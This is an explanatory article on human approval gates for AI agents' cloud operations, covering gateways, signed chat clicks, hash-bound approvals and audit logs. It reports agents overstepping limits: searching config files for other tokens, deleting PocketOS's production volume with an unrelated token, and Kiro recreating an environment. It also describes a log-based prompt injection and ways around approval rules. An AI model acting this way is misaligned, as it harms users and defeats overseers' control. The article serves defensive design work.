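# Human approval of AI agents' privileged operations on cloud infrastructure

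## What is a human approval gate for an AI agent's cloud operations?

A human approval gate is a point at which software holds an operation proposed by an AI agent until an authorised person, the approver, allows or refuses it. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as cloud commands, and choosing the next call from the results. Companies put these gates in front of agents that work on cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases and networks rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Much of this work is reading logs and settings, which does no harm. Privileged operations, such as editing a network rule or deleting a storage volume, change access, exposure, data or availability. A mistake in either of these can expose or destroy a service within seconds, so a person must approve the operation first.

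### How an agent changes a cloud

Every change a customer makes to cloud infrastructure reaches the provider as an API call, a structured request to the interface that the provider offers to programs. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of call: "get" retrieves data, "post" creates a resource, "put" updates one and "delete" destroys one. Engineers seldom write these calls by hand. They type commands in a terminal, write programs with the provider's libraries, click through a web portal, or describe the infrastructure they want in a file that a tool such as Terraform turns into calls. Because all four methods use the same interface, a check there covers all four, while a check on the terminal alone misses changes that an agent makes through the web portal.

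The provider carries out a call only if the caller has permission. A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves who the caller is. Permissions are often attached to a role. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that anyone who needs it can take on, if the role's policy allows them to. A role has no password of its own, and whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials that expire after at most twelve hours.

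An administrator gives an agent its power in the same way, by giving it an identity and attaching permissions. Microsoft sells an agent for Azure that diagnoses and repairs faults, and the company's *Execute Mitigations* sets out what the agent may do. The agent starts with read-only access. If an administrator then grants it the Contributor role on a group of resources, it can manage everything in that group, using the same commands an engineer would type.

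The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. The harness gives the model the task and the current state of things, and the model picks a tool and fills in the details. The harness then runs the call and returns the result to the model, and the next round begins. In every round, the harness has the finished command before running it, so an approval gate can be placed between those two steps.

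A task may give a person only one chance to intervene. Yang and colleagues built prototype agents on GPT-4-era models, now long out of date, and had them create virtual machines. The agent that typed commands needed 1.6 steps on average, while the one that clicked through the web portal needed 46. A person watching the screen could interrupt the portal agent halfway, but the command-line agent had usually finished before there was anything to interrupt.

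### An example: opening port 5432

An AWS security group is a firewall attached to a cloud resource. According to AWS, only traffic allowed by the group's rules reaches the resource. An inbound rule specifies a protocol, a port and a source. The port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine. Web servers use ports 80 and 443, and PostgreSQL, a widely used database, uses 5432 by default.

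The source specifies who may connect, usually as a range of internet addresses. An IPv4 address, the common kind, has 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash in a range is how many of the first digits a caller's address must match. A range ending in /32 contains a single address, and 203.0.113.0/24 contains 256. The range 0.0.0.0/0 requires no digits to match, so anyone on the internet may try to connect from any of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses.

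Allowing traffic from any IPv4 address (0.0.0.0/0) is sometimes right. AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases* gives that source for a web server, since anyone must be able to reach a public site. For a database, the guide recommends either a specific address range in the customer's own network or the security group of the machines that use the database.

Now suppose that a shop's application has lost the connection to its PostgreSQL database, and an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent reads the application's log and finds that connections time out. It lists the rules on the database's security group and discovers that none of them admits the application, perhaps because a colleague moved the application to new servers last week. The diagnosis is correct. The agent then proposes this command, where `sg-database` stands for the group's real identifier:

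```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress
    --group-id sg-database
    --protocol tcp --port 5432
    --cidr 0.0.0.0/0
```

A rule that admits only the application would do:

```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress
    --group-id sg-database
    --protocol tcp --port 5432
    --source-group sg-application
```

The two versions differ in the last line. Either one brings the shop back, so a connection test after the repair would pass with both. According to AWS's *authorize-security-group-ingress*, the narrow rule recognises machines by their private addresses, and the two groups must be in the same private network or in connected ones. If the application reaches the database by a public address, the narrow rule fails and the wide one works, so an agent could arrive at the wide one by trial and error.

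AWS applies a new rule to the machines in the group "as quickly as possible", so there is little time to catch the mistake after the command has run. With the open rule in place, the firewall no longer blocks outsiders. They can reach the database only if it also has a public address and a route from the internet, and they would still need a password or a flaw in the software to get the data.

### Why an agent might propose it

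Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the AI company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them can lead an agent to issue the exact command above.

The agent may be overeager. It understands that the engineer wants the shop back, but in trying to help, it goes further than the engineer would approve. It might know that the rule is wide and accept that because the wide rule is certain to work. Or it might find that its role is not allowed to edit security groups, and use an administrator's key it comes across in a configuration file. Anthropic records a similar case among its own staff, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Overreach means going beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Anthropic considers it tricky to catch because the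 agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving.

An agent can also make an honest mistake, without being overzealous, by misjudging the blast radius, which is the set of systems, data and people that the operation can affect if it is wrong. It may think the group protects only a test database when the production database uses it too. Or it may assume that the network is closed to the outside, so that "every address" means only those within the company.

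In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the attacker could use a form on the shop's website to get a sentence into the application's log saying that the approved fix for time-outs is to open port 5432 to all addresses. An agent reading the log to diagnose the fault could mistake the sentence for guidance and open the port, which the attacker could then reach.

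The last possibility is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might try to open outside access to the database and use a real outage to justify it. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. The post discusses Claude Opus 4.6, so the statement should not be taken to cover later models.

Anthropic attributes the past incidents it names, including an agent's attempt to run migrations against a production database, to overeagerness. These incidents come from one company's log of its own agents, so they are weak evidence of how common each reason is elsewhere. The proportions matter less for a gate, because blocking the action works whatever the reason. An approver can refuse a rule that opens a database port to every IP address (0.0.0.0/0) without knowing why the agent proposed it. However, the reason affects how far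 the approver can trust the agent's explanation. An overeager agent will probably describe the rule accurately and call it necessary. An agent that has made an honest mistake will describe it wrongly in good faith, and after a prompt injection the attacker may have supplied the wording.

### What makes it a gate

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three ways of involving a person: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation, in which the agent runs alone until a sign of risk stops it. A gate on cloud operations usually combines approval with escalation, so that people don't have to approve every log read. Microsoft's agent does this in Review mode, where it runs read-only commands immediately but holds commands that change something for approval. In Microsoft's example, the agent investigates an alert about high memory use on a production service. It then posts its evidence and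 a proposal to restart the service in the incident's discussion thread, with Approve and Deny buttons. The service restarts only after an administrator presses Approve.

A gate needs an enforcement point, a component that can refuse an operation regardless of what the agent decides. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "ask before you open any port to the internet", doesn't provide one. The model will often comply, but nothing refuses the command if it doesn't. An overeager agent may treat an outage as an exception, or it may act on a false approval in an injected message. Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish constraints that developers embed in prompts from rules that the harness enforces while the agent runs.

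Reviewing an agent's operations afterwards takes less effort than approving them beforehand, and is good enough where a person can undo the damage. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because version control lets people review the edits later. An engineer who finds an open port an hour later can delete the rule that opened it, but cannot recall any data a stranger copied in that hour.

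In automated policy enforcement, a program allows or refuses operations by fixed rules, and no person decides the individual case. A rule that forbids 0.0.0.0/0 on port 5432 would catch the example every time, and software called a policy engine can evaluate thousands of such rules. Microsoft's agent has some built in. For example, it never runs a delete command, in any mode, and sends the user to the Azure portal to do the deletion by hand. This stops sensible deletions as well as disastrous ones. The main argument for asking a person is that a person can take the circumstances into account. On port 443, the source 0.0.0.0/0 is correct for the shop's front page but probably a mistake for its internal accounts system, and a rule that looks only at the port and the source cannot distinguish the two cases.

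Approval is also different from permission. Microsoft's *Run Modes* treats them as separate conditions that the agent must meet. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the mode determines whether it has to ask first. When the agent's own identity lacks permission for a command, the button changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions", and an administrator who presses it lets the agent run the command with the administrator's credentials. The approver ought to notice the change in wording, because this click grants access as well as approval.

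How much a gate covers depends on its settings. Microsoft's Review mode holds changes to Azure infrastructure for approval, but the agent can send emails and Teams messages without approval unless the company adds further controls. New agents start in Review mode, but Microsoft lists Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards, as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. A company could easily believe it has a gate and then find that a repair went ahead without approval. Requiring approval for everything doesn't solve the problem, because people who answer too many requests stop reading them (approval fatigue).

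### From ChatOps to approval buttons

Engineers were running infrastructure from chat rooms years before AI agents could. Newland (2012), in *Puppet at GitHub / ChatOps*, explained how GitHub's operations team did most of its work through Hubot, a bot that ran commands people typed in the team's chat room. To change a server's configuration, an engineer used Hubot to check that the automated tests had passed and to apply the change to a trial server. A cautious engineer could then request a dry run on a production server, which previewed the change without making it. The change went live only after that, and the engineer then called up a graph of the server's load to see whether anything had broken.

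Newland worked this way mainly for visibility and convenience rather than safety. Everyone in the room saw each command and its result, so new colleagues learned by watching and nobody had to ask who was deploying what. The team worked remotely and already used the chat room constantly. Engineers on call could also run commands from a phone. *Meet Hubot*, an introduction to the bot, credits Newland with coining the name ChatOps. The practice spread beyond GitHub. *ChatOps at Shopify* (Niyonkuru, 2017) describes engineers at the e-commerce company using bots to query their infrastructure and rebalance traffic.

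The approval button came from office paperwork. In June 2016 the chat company Slack introduced message buttons, which let people act on a notification without leaving the conversation. Clancy (2016) reported that a dozen outside services supported them at launch and that more than three million people used Slack every day. Slack's example, quoted in Constellation Research's *Slack Aims for Stickiness, Improved User Productivity with Message Buttons* (2016), was an expense report that a manager settles by tapping Approve or Deny.

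When agents began to need permission for cloud operations, chat was the obvious place to ask, probably for the reasons Newland had given. The people who could answer were already there, where they could see the incident being discussed, and they had the app on their phones. But at GitHub an engineer thought of the command, typed it and watched a bot carry it out, whereas in the port 5432 example the agent has diagnosed the problem and written the command. The approver, who may have just woken up, has to judge that work from a short message.

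## How does an approval request reach a chat channel, and how does the answer come back?

In the port 5432 example, the agent has written a command that would open the shop's database port to every address. A gateway, a program that all the agent's tool calls pass through, holds the command. The company's approval service saves the command and posts a message in Slack or Teams with Approve and Deny buttons. When someone presses a button, the chat provider sends a request back to the approval service. Before anything runs, the service must check that the request came from the chat provider, that the person who clicked may approve this operation, and that the command about to run is the one in the message.

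### Intercepting and classifying the command

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a gateway for agents that work on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The paper presents one researcher's design and reports no measurements. For each call, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, which applies fixed rules to determine whether the call may run, may run after approval, or may not run. The engine needs the arguments because a call's danger often depends on them. Changing the number of running copies of an application is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the application down. Likewise, a rule that checks only for `authorize-security-group-ingress` can't distinguish the narrow repair from the wide one.

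The gateway also has to act on the whole answer. In Podala Narasimha's sample policy the answer has two fields, and a request to restart a production service returns "true" for both "allow" and "approval". A gateway that read only the first field would restart the service without asking anyone. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, write a similar two-part answer as

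$$\text{Eval}(q,\Pi) = (d,\Gamma)$$

where *q* is the request, Π the set of policies, *d* the decision and Γ a set of obligations, which can include human approval. For a gate to work, a decision to allow must take effect only after the gateway has met every obligation in Γ.

A language model should not make the final decision on which commands need approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build agents, warns against using a classifier model that reads the same untrusted content as the request. If a false log entry can lead the agent to open the port, it may also lead the classifier to mark the command as low-risk. A model can still classify commands, as long as fixed rules check its output afterwards.

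Microsoft's agent for Azure classifies tool calls by matching patterns against the tool's name and, for commands, the command's text. For example, `bash(az * delete *)` matches Azure delete commands typed in a shell. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the agent's software checks "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, then "ask" rules, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule. Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation. Microsoft's *User roles* states that a Standard User can request actions but not approve them. Together, the two pages suggest that a Standard User could bypass approval by adding an allow rule. An administrator can prevent this with a global deny rule, but that blocks the operation even when it is appropriate.

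An ask rule pauses the agent for approval in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the software approves the call automatically. Microsoft's *Managed connectors*, which covers the agent's links to outside services, warns that this "completely bypasses the approval guardrail". An administrator who writes an ask rule should therefore also check the mode of each response plan.

### Saving the request while a person decides

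An approver may take an hour to answer, and the waiting program could crash or restart before then. The approval service therefore saves the request in durable storage, including the exact command and where the work should resume. AWS recommends saving this, along with the agent's reasoning and the data it used, before sending the notification. Otherwise, a quick approver could answer before the service has saved the request.

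AWS offers a ready-made way to wait in Step Functions, a service that runs a workflow as a series of states. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains how a developer adds the ending `.waitForTaskToken` to a state that sends a message. For the port rule, it would work like this:

1. The workflow reaches the approval state, and Step Functions generates a task token, a random string that identifies this particular pause.
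2. Step Functions sends the token and the proposed command to the approval application, for example through a message queue, and the workflow stops.
3. The application shows the command to the approver and waits for a decision.
4. If the approver agrees, the application returns the token to Step Functions in a call named SendTaskSuccess. The workflow moves to its next state, which runs the command.
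5. If the approver refuses, the application returns the token with SendTaskFailure. The state fails, and the workflow never reaches the command.

The approval application calls Step Functions on the approver's behalf, so it holds the credentials and the approver only needs access to the application. The agent should have neither the credentials nor access to the application. AWS's *send_task_failure* lists two optional fields, an error code and a longer explanation of the cause. The explanation can include the approver's reason for refusing, which the workflow can pass on to the agent.

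In AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, a tutorial with complete code, the approve and reject buttons both call SendTaskSuccess. The name can mislead, because the call reports only that the task finished. One button sends the text "Approved!" and the other "Rejected!", and the next state branches on that text. A developer who copied the code but left out that state would run commands that people had rejected. Using SendTaskFailure for rejections avoids this.

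The tutorial is a poor model for a production gate in other ways too. It emails the approver two links, each containing the task token, and the web address behind them requires no login. Anyone who receives a forwarded copy can approve the request, as can a mail filter that opens links to scan them. The workflow records the email address that the developer entered during set-up, regardless of who clicked. The code also writes the full approval link to a log, where an agent that reads logs to diagnose faults might find it.

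Keeping the token on the server is safer. cloudonaut's *AWS Step Functions* describes a workflow that waits for a status update from GitHub, saves the token in a database table, and looks it up when the update arrives. An approval service can do the same and put only a request number in the button. Someone who learns the number would still have to get past the service's checks to resume the workflow.

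Long waits cause a different problem for agents hosted on AWS's AgentCore Runtime. According to AWS, the service sends each agent health checks and ends the session after 15 minutes without a response. Code that stops to wait for an approver can block those responses, so the developer has to run the wait separately to let the agent keep reporting that it is busy.

### User confirmation and return of control in Bedrock

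AWS compares the Step Functions method with two simpler ways of asking a person for approval in Amazon Bedrock Agents, another of its services for building agents. In one, called user confirmation, the agent pauses before running a particular function and sends the function's name and parameters to the application the person is using. The application shows them to the person and returns a yes or no answer.

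With return of control, Bedrock passes the function call to the application to handle. The application can ask a person, check the parameters against its own rules, change them or reject the call. For the port rule, it could replace 0.0.0.0/0 with the application's security group before showing the command to anyone. Developers turn on return of control for a whole action group, which is a set of related functions. If log reads and firewall changes share a group, the application receives both and has to separate them.

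Neither method includes a chat message, a timeout or a second approver, so the application's developer has to build them. AWS recommends both methods when the person using the application is also the approver. For example, an engineer chatting with the agent about the outage can answer on the spot. Step Functions suits a company that wants someone else to decide, perhaps an hour later.

### Proving that the click came from the chat provider

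When an approver presses a button in Slack, Slack sends an HTTP request, the kind a web browser sends, to the approval service. The service usually has a public web address for receiving these, so an attacker could send it a request that looks just like an approval. To prevent this, Slack and the service share a signing secret, and Slack's developer documentation explains how to use it. Slack computes a signature for each request:

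```
signature = "v0=" + HMAC-SHA256(signing secret,
                                "v0:" + timestamp + ":" + request body)
```

HMAC-SHA256 turns a secret and a text into a fixed-length code. Without the secret, nobody can produce the right code for a new text. The approval service repeats this calculation on the request it received and compares the result with the signature in the request's header. If a forger changes "deny" to "approve", the signature no longer matches. The service must use the body exactly as it arrived, because unpacking and rebuilding the data may change the spacing or the order of the fields, and the service would then reject a genuine click.

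An attacker who had recorded a genuine click could resend it with its original signature. Slack therefore includes the time in the signed text, and its example code ignores any request whose timestamp differs from the service's clock by more than five minutes. A copy sent within that window would still pass, so the service also has to refuse a second answer to the same approval request. Slack also supports mutual TLS as an alternative to signatures, in which the company's server checks a certificate identifying Slack when the connection opens.

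AWS also uses signatures at the start of the process. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how an alarm starts an investigation by AWS DevOps Agent, the company's operations agent. A small program signs the alarm's data with a secret before sending it to the agent. Without the signature, an outsider could start investigations with fake alarms.

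A Teams bot receives clicks through Microsoft's bot service, which attaches a signed token to each request. The bot checks the token against public keys that Microsoft publishes, so the two sides don't need a shared signing secret. The token identifies the bot it is meant for and has an expiry time. Unlike Slack's signature, it doesn't cover the request body. The encrypted connection protects the body instead.

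Some companies may prefer to use chat only for the notification. When Microsoft's Azure agent posts to Teams about an investigation, the message contains a "View thread" link to the agent's own portal, according to Microsoft's *Send notifications*. An approver can follow the link, log in, read the whole investigation and decide there. This takes longer than pressing a button in the channel, but the company's own login establishes who is deciding.

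AWS DevOps Agent has been able to hold conversations in Slack since 1 September 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Update] AWS DevOps Agent's Slack integration now features two-way communication functionality* (2026). A typed reply is a weaker form of approval than clicking a button, because if an engineer writes "fine, go ahead" in a busy channel, a model has to work out which proposal they meant. A button refers to one saved request, and ordinary code can process the answer.

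### Checking who clicked

A valid signature proves that Slack sent the request, but everyone in the channel can see the buttons, so the service still has to check who clicked and whether that person may approve. Slack's sample request contains a user ID, a username and the ID of the workspace, which is the company's area in Slack. The service should look up the user ID and workspace ID in the company's staff directory, rather than the username, which people can change. The workspace ID matters in channels shared with other companies, where an outside contractor might press the button. This step is easier in Teams, where a click usually includes the person's ID in Microsoft Entra, the directory that many companies already use for staff accounts.

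The service should check the directory when someone clicks the button, because a person who could approve when the message went out may since have left the on-call rota or the company. Hiding the button from people who can't use it is convenient but doesn't replace this check. Microsoft says its portal sometimes shows buttons to users who lack the right role, but the server refuses the operation when they press one.

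Even a correct match only shows which chat account was used. If an attacker has taken over an engineer's Slack session, Slack will sign the attacker's clicks like any others. For higher-risk operations, AWS suggests approval by several people or "out-of-band" approval through a separate channel. For instance, a company could have the approver confirm on a page that requires a fresh login.

The company must also decide whether people can approve their own requests. In Microsoft's example, an engineer with the Standard User role asks the agent to fix a configuration problem, and a manager with the Administrator role approves the plan. However, an Administrator can both make and approve a request, so the roles require a different approver only when a Standard User makes the request. To prevent self-approval, a service has to match both accounts to the staff directory and check that they belong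 to different people. Otherwise, someone could make a request under one account and approve it under another.

Self-approval has some value, because the engineer who asked for the database repair didn't write the command and could still notice that it opens the port to every address. But the same engineer wants the shop back online and may have believed the agent's diagnosis before seeing the command. Self-approval also doesn't stop staff from using the agent to get around their own permissions, a threat that Podala Narasimha includes in his design. Requiring a second person helps with both problems, but it means waking someone else at night. If an alarm started the agent, there is no requester to exclude, so any authorised approver can decide.

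### Tying the approval to one command

Suppose the agent proposes the narrow rule and the approver agrees. If the service records only that the agent may change `sg-database`, the approval covers too much. If the narrow rule didn't restore the connection, the agent might send the wide one next, and the service would allow it even though nobody had approved it.

Podala Narasimha prevents this by tying each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The service computes the hash when the agent proposes the command and again just before running it. If `--source-group sg-application` has become `--cidr 0.0.0.0/0`, the hashes differ and the service refuses to run the command. The service should first put the arguments in a fixed order so that the same command always gives the same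 hash. It should also include the cloud account and region in the hash, because a command that is harmless in a test account may not be harmless elsewhere.

A service can prevent the switch by running its own saved copy of the command, so that the agent never sends it a second time. The hash still shows whether anyone has altered the saved copy since the message went out. In either case, the hash covers only the text of the command. After someone approves `sh repair.sh`, the agent could rewrite the script without changing the hash. The service should also hash the script's contents, or refuse commands that run script files.

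Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* explains that AWS DevOps Agent carries out an approved action using temporary credentials with a session policy, an extra restriction that lasts only for that session. The agent can do only what both its role and the session policy allow. After someone approves a change to a security group rule, for example, the session can perform only that operation. AWS's own permission check enforces this limit, even if the agent tries something different. But if the policy names only the operation, the agent could add a broader rule than the one approved, because both use `authorize-security-group-ingress`. Checking the arguments as well would prevent this. These details may change, since AWS has introduced a successor called AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops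 Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

An approval should also expire and work only once. Someone who approves a command during an outage relies on facts that may have changed by the afternoon. Single use matters most for commands that have a new effect each time they run. If the agent repeats an approved restart because the first one didn't help, it interrupts the service again without asking. Two approvers might also press the button at almost the same moment. Step Functions handles this case itself, since according to AWS's *SendTaskSuccess* it returns an error if the token has expired or its task has already closed. A service that keeps its own records needs a database update that succeeds only while the request is pending, so that only the first click counts.

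### When the infrastructure changes before the command runs

The command that the approver saw may be wrong by the time it runs. While the request waits, a colleague might restore the missing rule by hand, so the shop no longer needs the repair. Or someone might attach `sg-database` to a second database, so the command would expose both. The hash would still match in either case, because the command's text hasn't changed.

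In Podala Narasimha's design, even after an engineer approves a call, the Kubernetes server checks it at execution against permissions and fixed rules, including one that stops agents from scaling an application to zero. This catches commands that break a rule, even when the gateway has made a mistake. But the rules would not detect that a colleague had already fixed the fault.

To detect that, the service can save the relevant facts with the request. For the port rule, it would record the group's existing rules and the machines that use the group. Just before running the command, it reads them again. If anything has changed, it cancels the approval and asks again with the new facts. It could still miss a change made in the last fraction of a second. The service should avoid checking too many facts, since a busy system changes constantly and approvers would see the same request over and over.

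The listing below puts these steps together. It is simplified, and the ten-minute limit is only an example.

```
on proposal(requester, command):
    result = apply_fixed_rules(command)
    if result is DENY:   refuse and log
    if result is ALLOW:  run and log
    if result is ASK:
        save request with id, requester, command, hash(command),
             relevant_facts(command), expiry = now + 10 minutes,
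             status = PENDING
        post message with Approve and Deny buttons for id

on click(message_from_slack):
    refuse unless signature and timestamp are valid
    request = load(id from button)
    person  = find_in_staff_directory(workspace_id, user_id)
    refuse unless person may decide this request
    refuse if person is request.requester
    refuse if now is after request.expiry
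    change status from PENDING to APPROVED or DENIED,
        or refuse if it is no longer PENDING
    if APPROVED:
        cancel unless hash(request.command) equals request.hash
        cancel and ask again if relevant_facts have changed
        cancel if apply_fixed_rules(request.command) is DENY
        run request.command
    log the decision and the result
```

If the service crashes while the command is running, it may have no record of whether the command took effect. It should then check the state of the cloud before doing anything else. For the port rule, it can list the group's rules and look for the new one.

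Some fixes can be approved through a pull request instead of a chat message. On its DevOps blog, AWS describes a coding agent that writes the repair as a change to the files that define the infrastructure. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before accepting it. Once a developer approves the change, an automated process applies it. The reviewer sees exactly which lines will change, and the project keeps a history. This is usually slower than pressing a button in chat, so it suits a planned firewall change better than an urgent repair, such as bringing an online shop back up.

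### When nobody answers

Without a time limit, a request can stay open too long. AWS notes that a Step Functions workflow can wait up to a year for a task token, so an engineer clearing out old messages could approve a command requested during an outage that ended months ago.

A developer can set a shorter limit in seconds. In one AWS example the limit is 600, so the state fails with a `States.Timeout` error if no valid token comes back within ten minutes. The workflow can catch that error and notify a second approver. If that person doesn't answer either, it can notify a manager or stop. AWS recommends ending with a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation. If three people had ten minutes each and none answered, the port request would end after half an hour with the port still closed.

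Each new attempt gets a new token. If the first approver later presses the old button, Step Functions rejects the old token, and the application should tell the approver that the request has expired. The application should also remove the buttons from the old message so that nobody thinks they have approved an operation that never ran.

While the command is blocked, the shop stays offline as the request goes from one person to the next. But if the command ran after a timeout, an unanswered request would count as approved, and an attacker who had planted instructions in a log would only need to wait until everyone was asleep. Long outages caused by unanswered requests are a reason to shorten the time limits or add approvers.

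### What the service should record

AWS recommends recording the approver's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. Step Functions can log the workflow's history, but only if the developer switches logging on. That history doesn't show which person pressed the button, so the approval application has to add it, along with the reason for the decision. In the port 5432 example, a complete record might look like this:

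| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 4817, the full command and its hash |
| Origin | The engineer who asked for the repair, and the agent's session |
| Reason for asking | A rule that holds any change to a production security group |
| First notification | 03:02, to the on-call engineer |
| Escalation | 03:12, to the second approver after no answer |
| Approver | Staff directory ID and Slack user ID |
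| Decision | Denied at 03:14 |
| Approver's reason | "Use sg-application as the source" |
| Result | Command not run |

The record should distinguish an approval by a person from an automatic one. In Microsoft's Autonomous mode, for example, a command under an ask rule runs without anyone seeing it, so logging it only as "approved" would be misleading.

The cloud provider logs the calls it receives, but its log shows the identity that made each call, which will often be the agent's role. Podala Narasimha links every step in a single trace, from the first alert to the entry in the server's log. If the approval record and the provider's log share a request number, an investigator who finds an open port can look up who approved it and what the message said. A change by the agent with no matching request number bypassed the approval gate.

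## What stops the agent from acting without approval?

An approval gate stops only the operations that reach it. The cloud provider carries out any permitted call made with a valid credential, whether or not someone has pressed Approve in Slack. If the agent in the port 5432 example has or can find a credential that can edit security groups, it can make the change without approval. The gate is effective when the agent has no other way to perform the operation, which depends on where the check happens and who holds the credential.

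### In the prompt, in the agent's software, or outside both

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest check to add, but it can't block a command. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's tool calls, and requires every safeguard to hold even then. He accepts that prompts and model training make harm less likely. But they don't guarantee safety, and an attacker can search for the cases where they fail.

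A check in the harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, is stronger because ordinary code holds the command until a person answers. It needs no new infrastructure and probably catches most honest mistakes. But it covers only the commands its developers thought to hold. It also usually runs on the engineer's machine, where the agent may be able to read the same files and keys as the engineer.

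A company can enforce approval outside the agent by giving the credential only to a separate program. In Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, tool servers behind a gateway hold the credentials, and network rules prevent the agent from connecting directly to the Kubernetes server. If a false log entry misled the agent into repeatedly asking the gateway to open port 5432, each request would still wait for a person's approval. The company has to build and maintain a tool for every task it gives the agent. It also has to protect the gateway, since anyone who controls the gateway controls the credentials.

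### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database on Railway, a cloud provider, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted an account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

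The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before they go live. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also gave full authority over Railway's API, including the power to delete volumes.

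The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the production data. Crane said this took nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation. According to Crane, Railway also stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could find was three months old.

PocketOS had safety rules in the agent's instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted one that forbade destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git is a version control tool, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover storage volumes. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a blog post by the software company ServiceNow based on an interview with Crane, describes a broader ban on destructive commands. Either way, the rule was only text. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.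 If so, it misjudged the blast radius as well as overstepping its authority. But ServiceNow rightly warns that an explanation written afterwards may have no connection to what caused the action, so a session log is better evidence.

Cursor also advertised checks in its own software. Crane quotes documentation about guardrails that can stop tool calls from destroying production environments. He reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode. Cursor markets this mode as keeping the agent to read-only work until the user approves a plan. Crane's post doesn't establish which of these checks were on during the deletion, so it is weak evidence about how well they work.

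Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so accounts of the damage differ. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

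The deleted data could be recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of their making contact. The chief executive confirmed this to ABC News. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the data as recovered "apparently in full". The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, with no known permanent loss of data.

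Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full power, writing that narrower tokens existed but the screen for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. He describes a project token as limiting its holder to a particular project and environment, but doesn't mention a way to limit one to a single task, such as editing domains. With a staging token, the agent should have been unable to delete the production volume, though it might still have done so with a production token.

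An approval gate on the agent's assigned Railway tools would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent used a token from outside them.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

Excess permissions also caused an outage at AWS in December 2025, although Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about AI's role. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China.

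According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's sources said the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers and their output didn't go through the usual approval. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change. In this case, Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

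Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the "extremely limited event" affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The statement gives no duration. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The newspaper had also reported a second incident, which The Decoder links to another coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

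If the newspaper is right, AWS had an approval step, but the agent's permissions let it act without approval. Two-person approval was part of Kiro's normal procedure, but it should have been a condition of deleting a production environment. If Amazon is right, the role was dangerous whoever used it, so the approval requirement should cover both people and agents.

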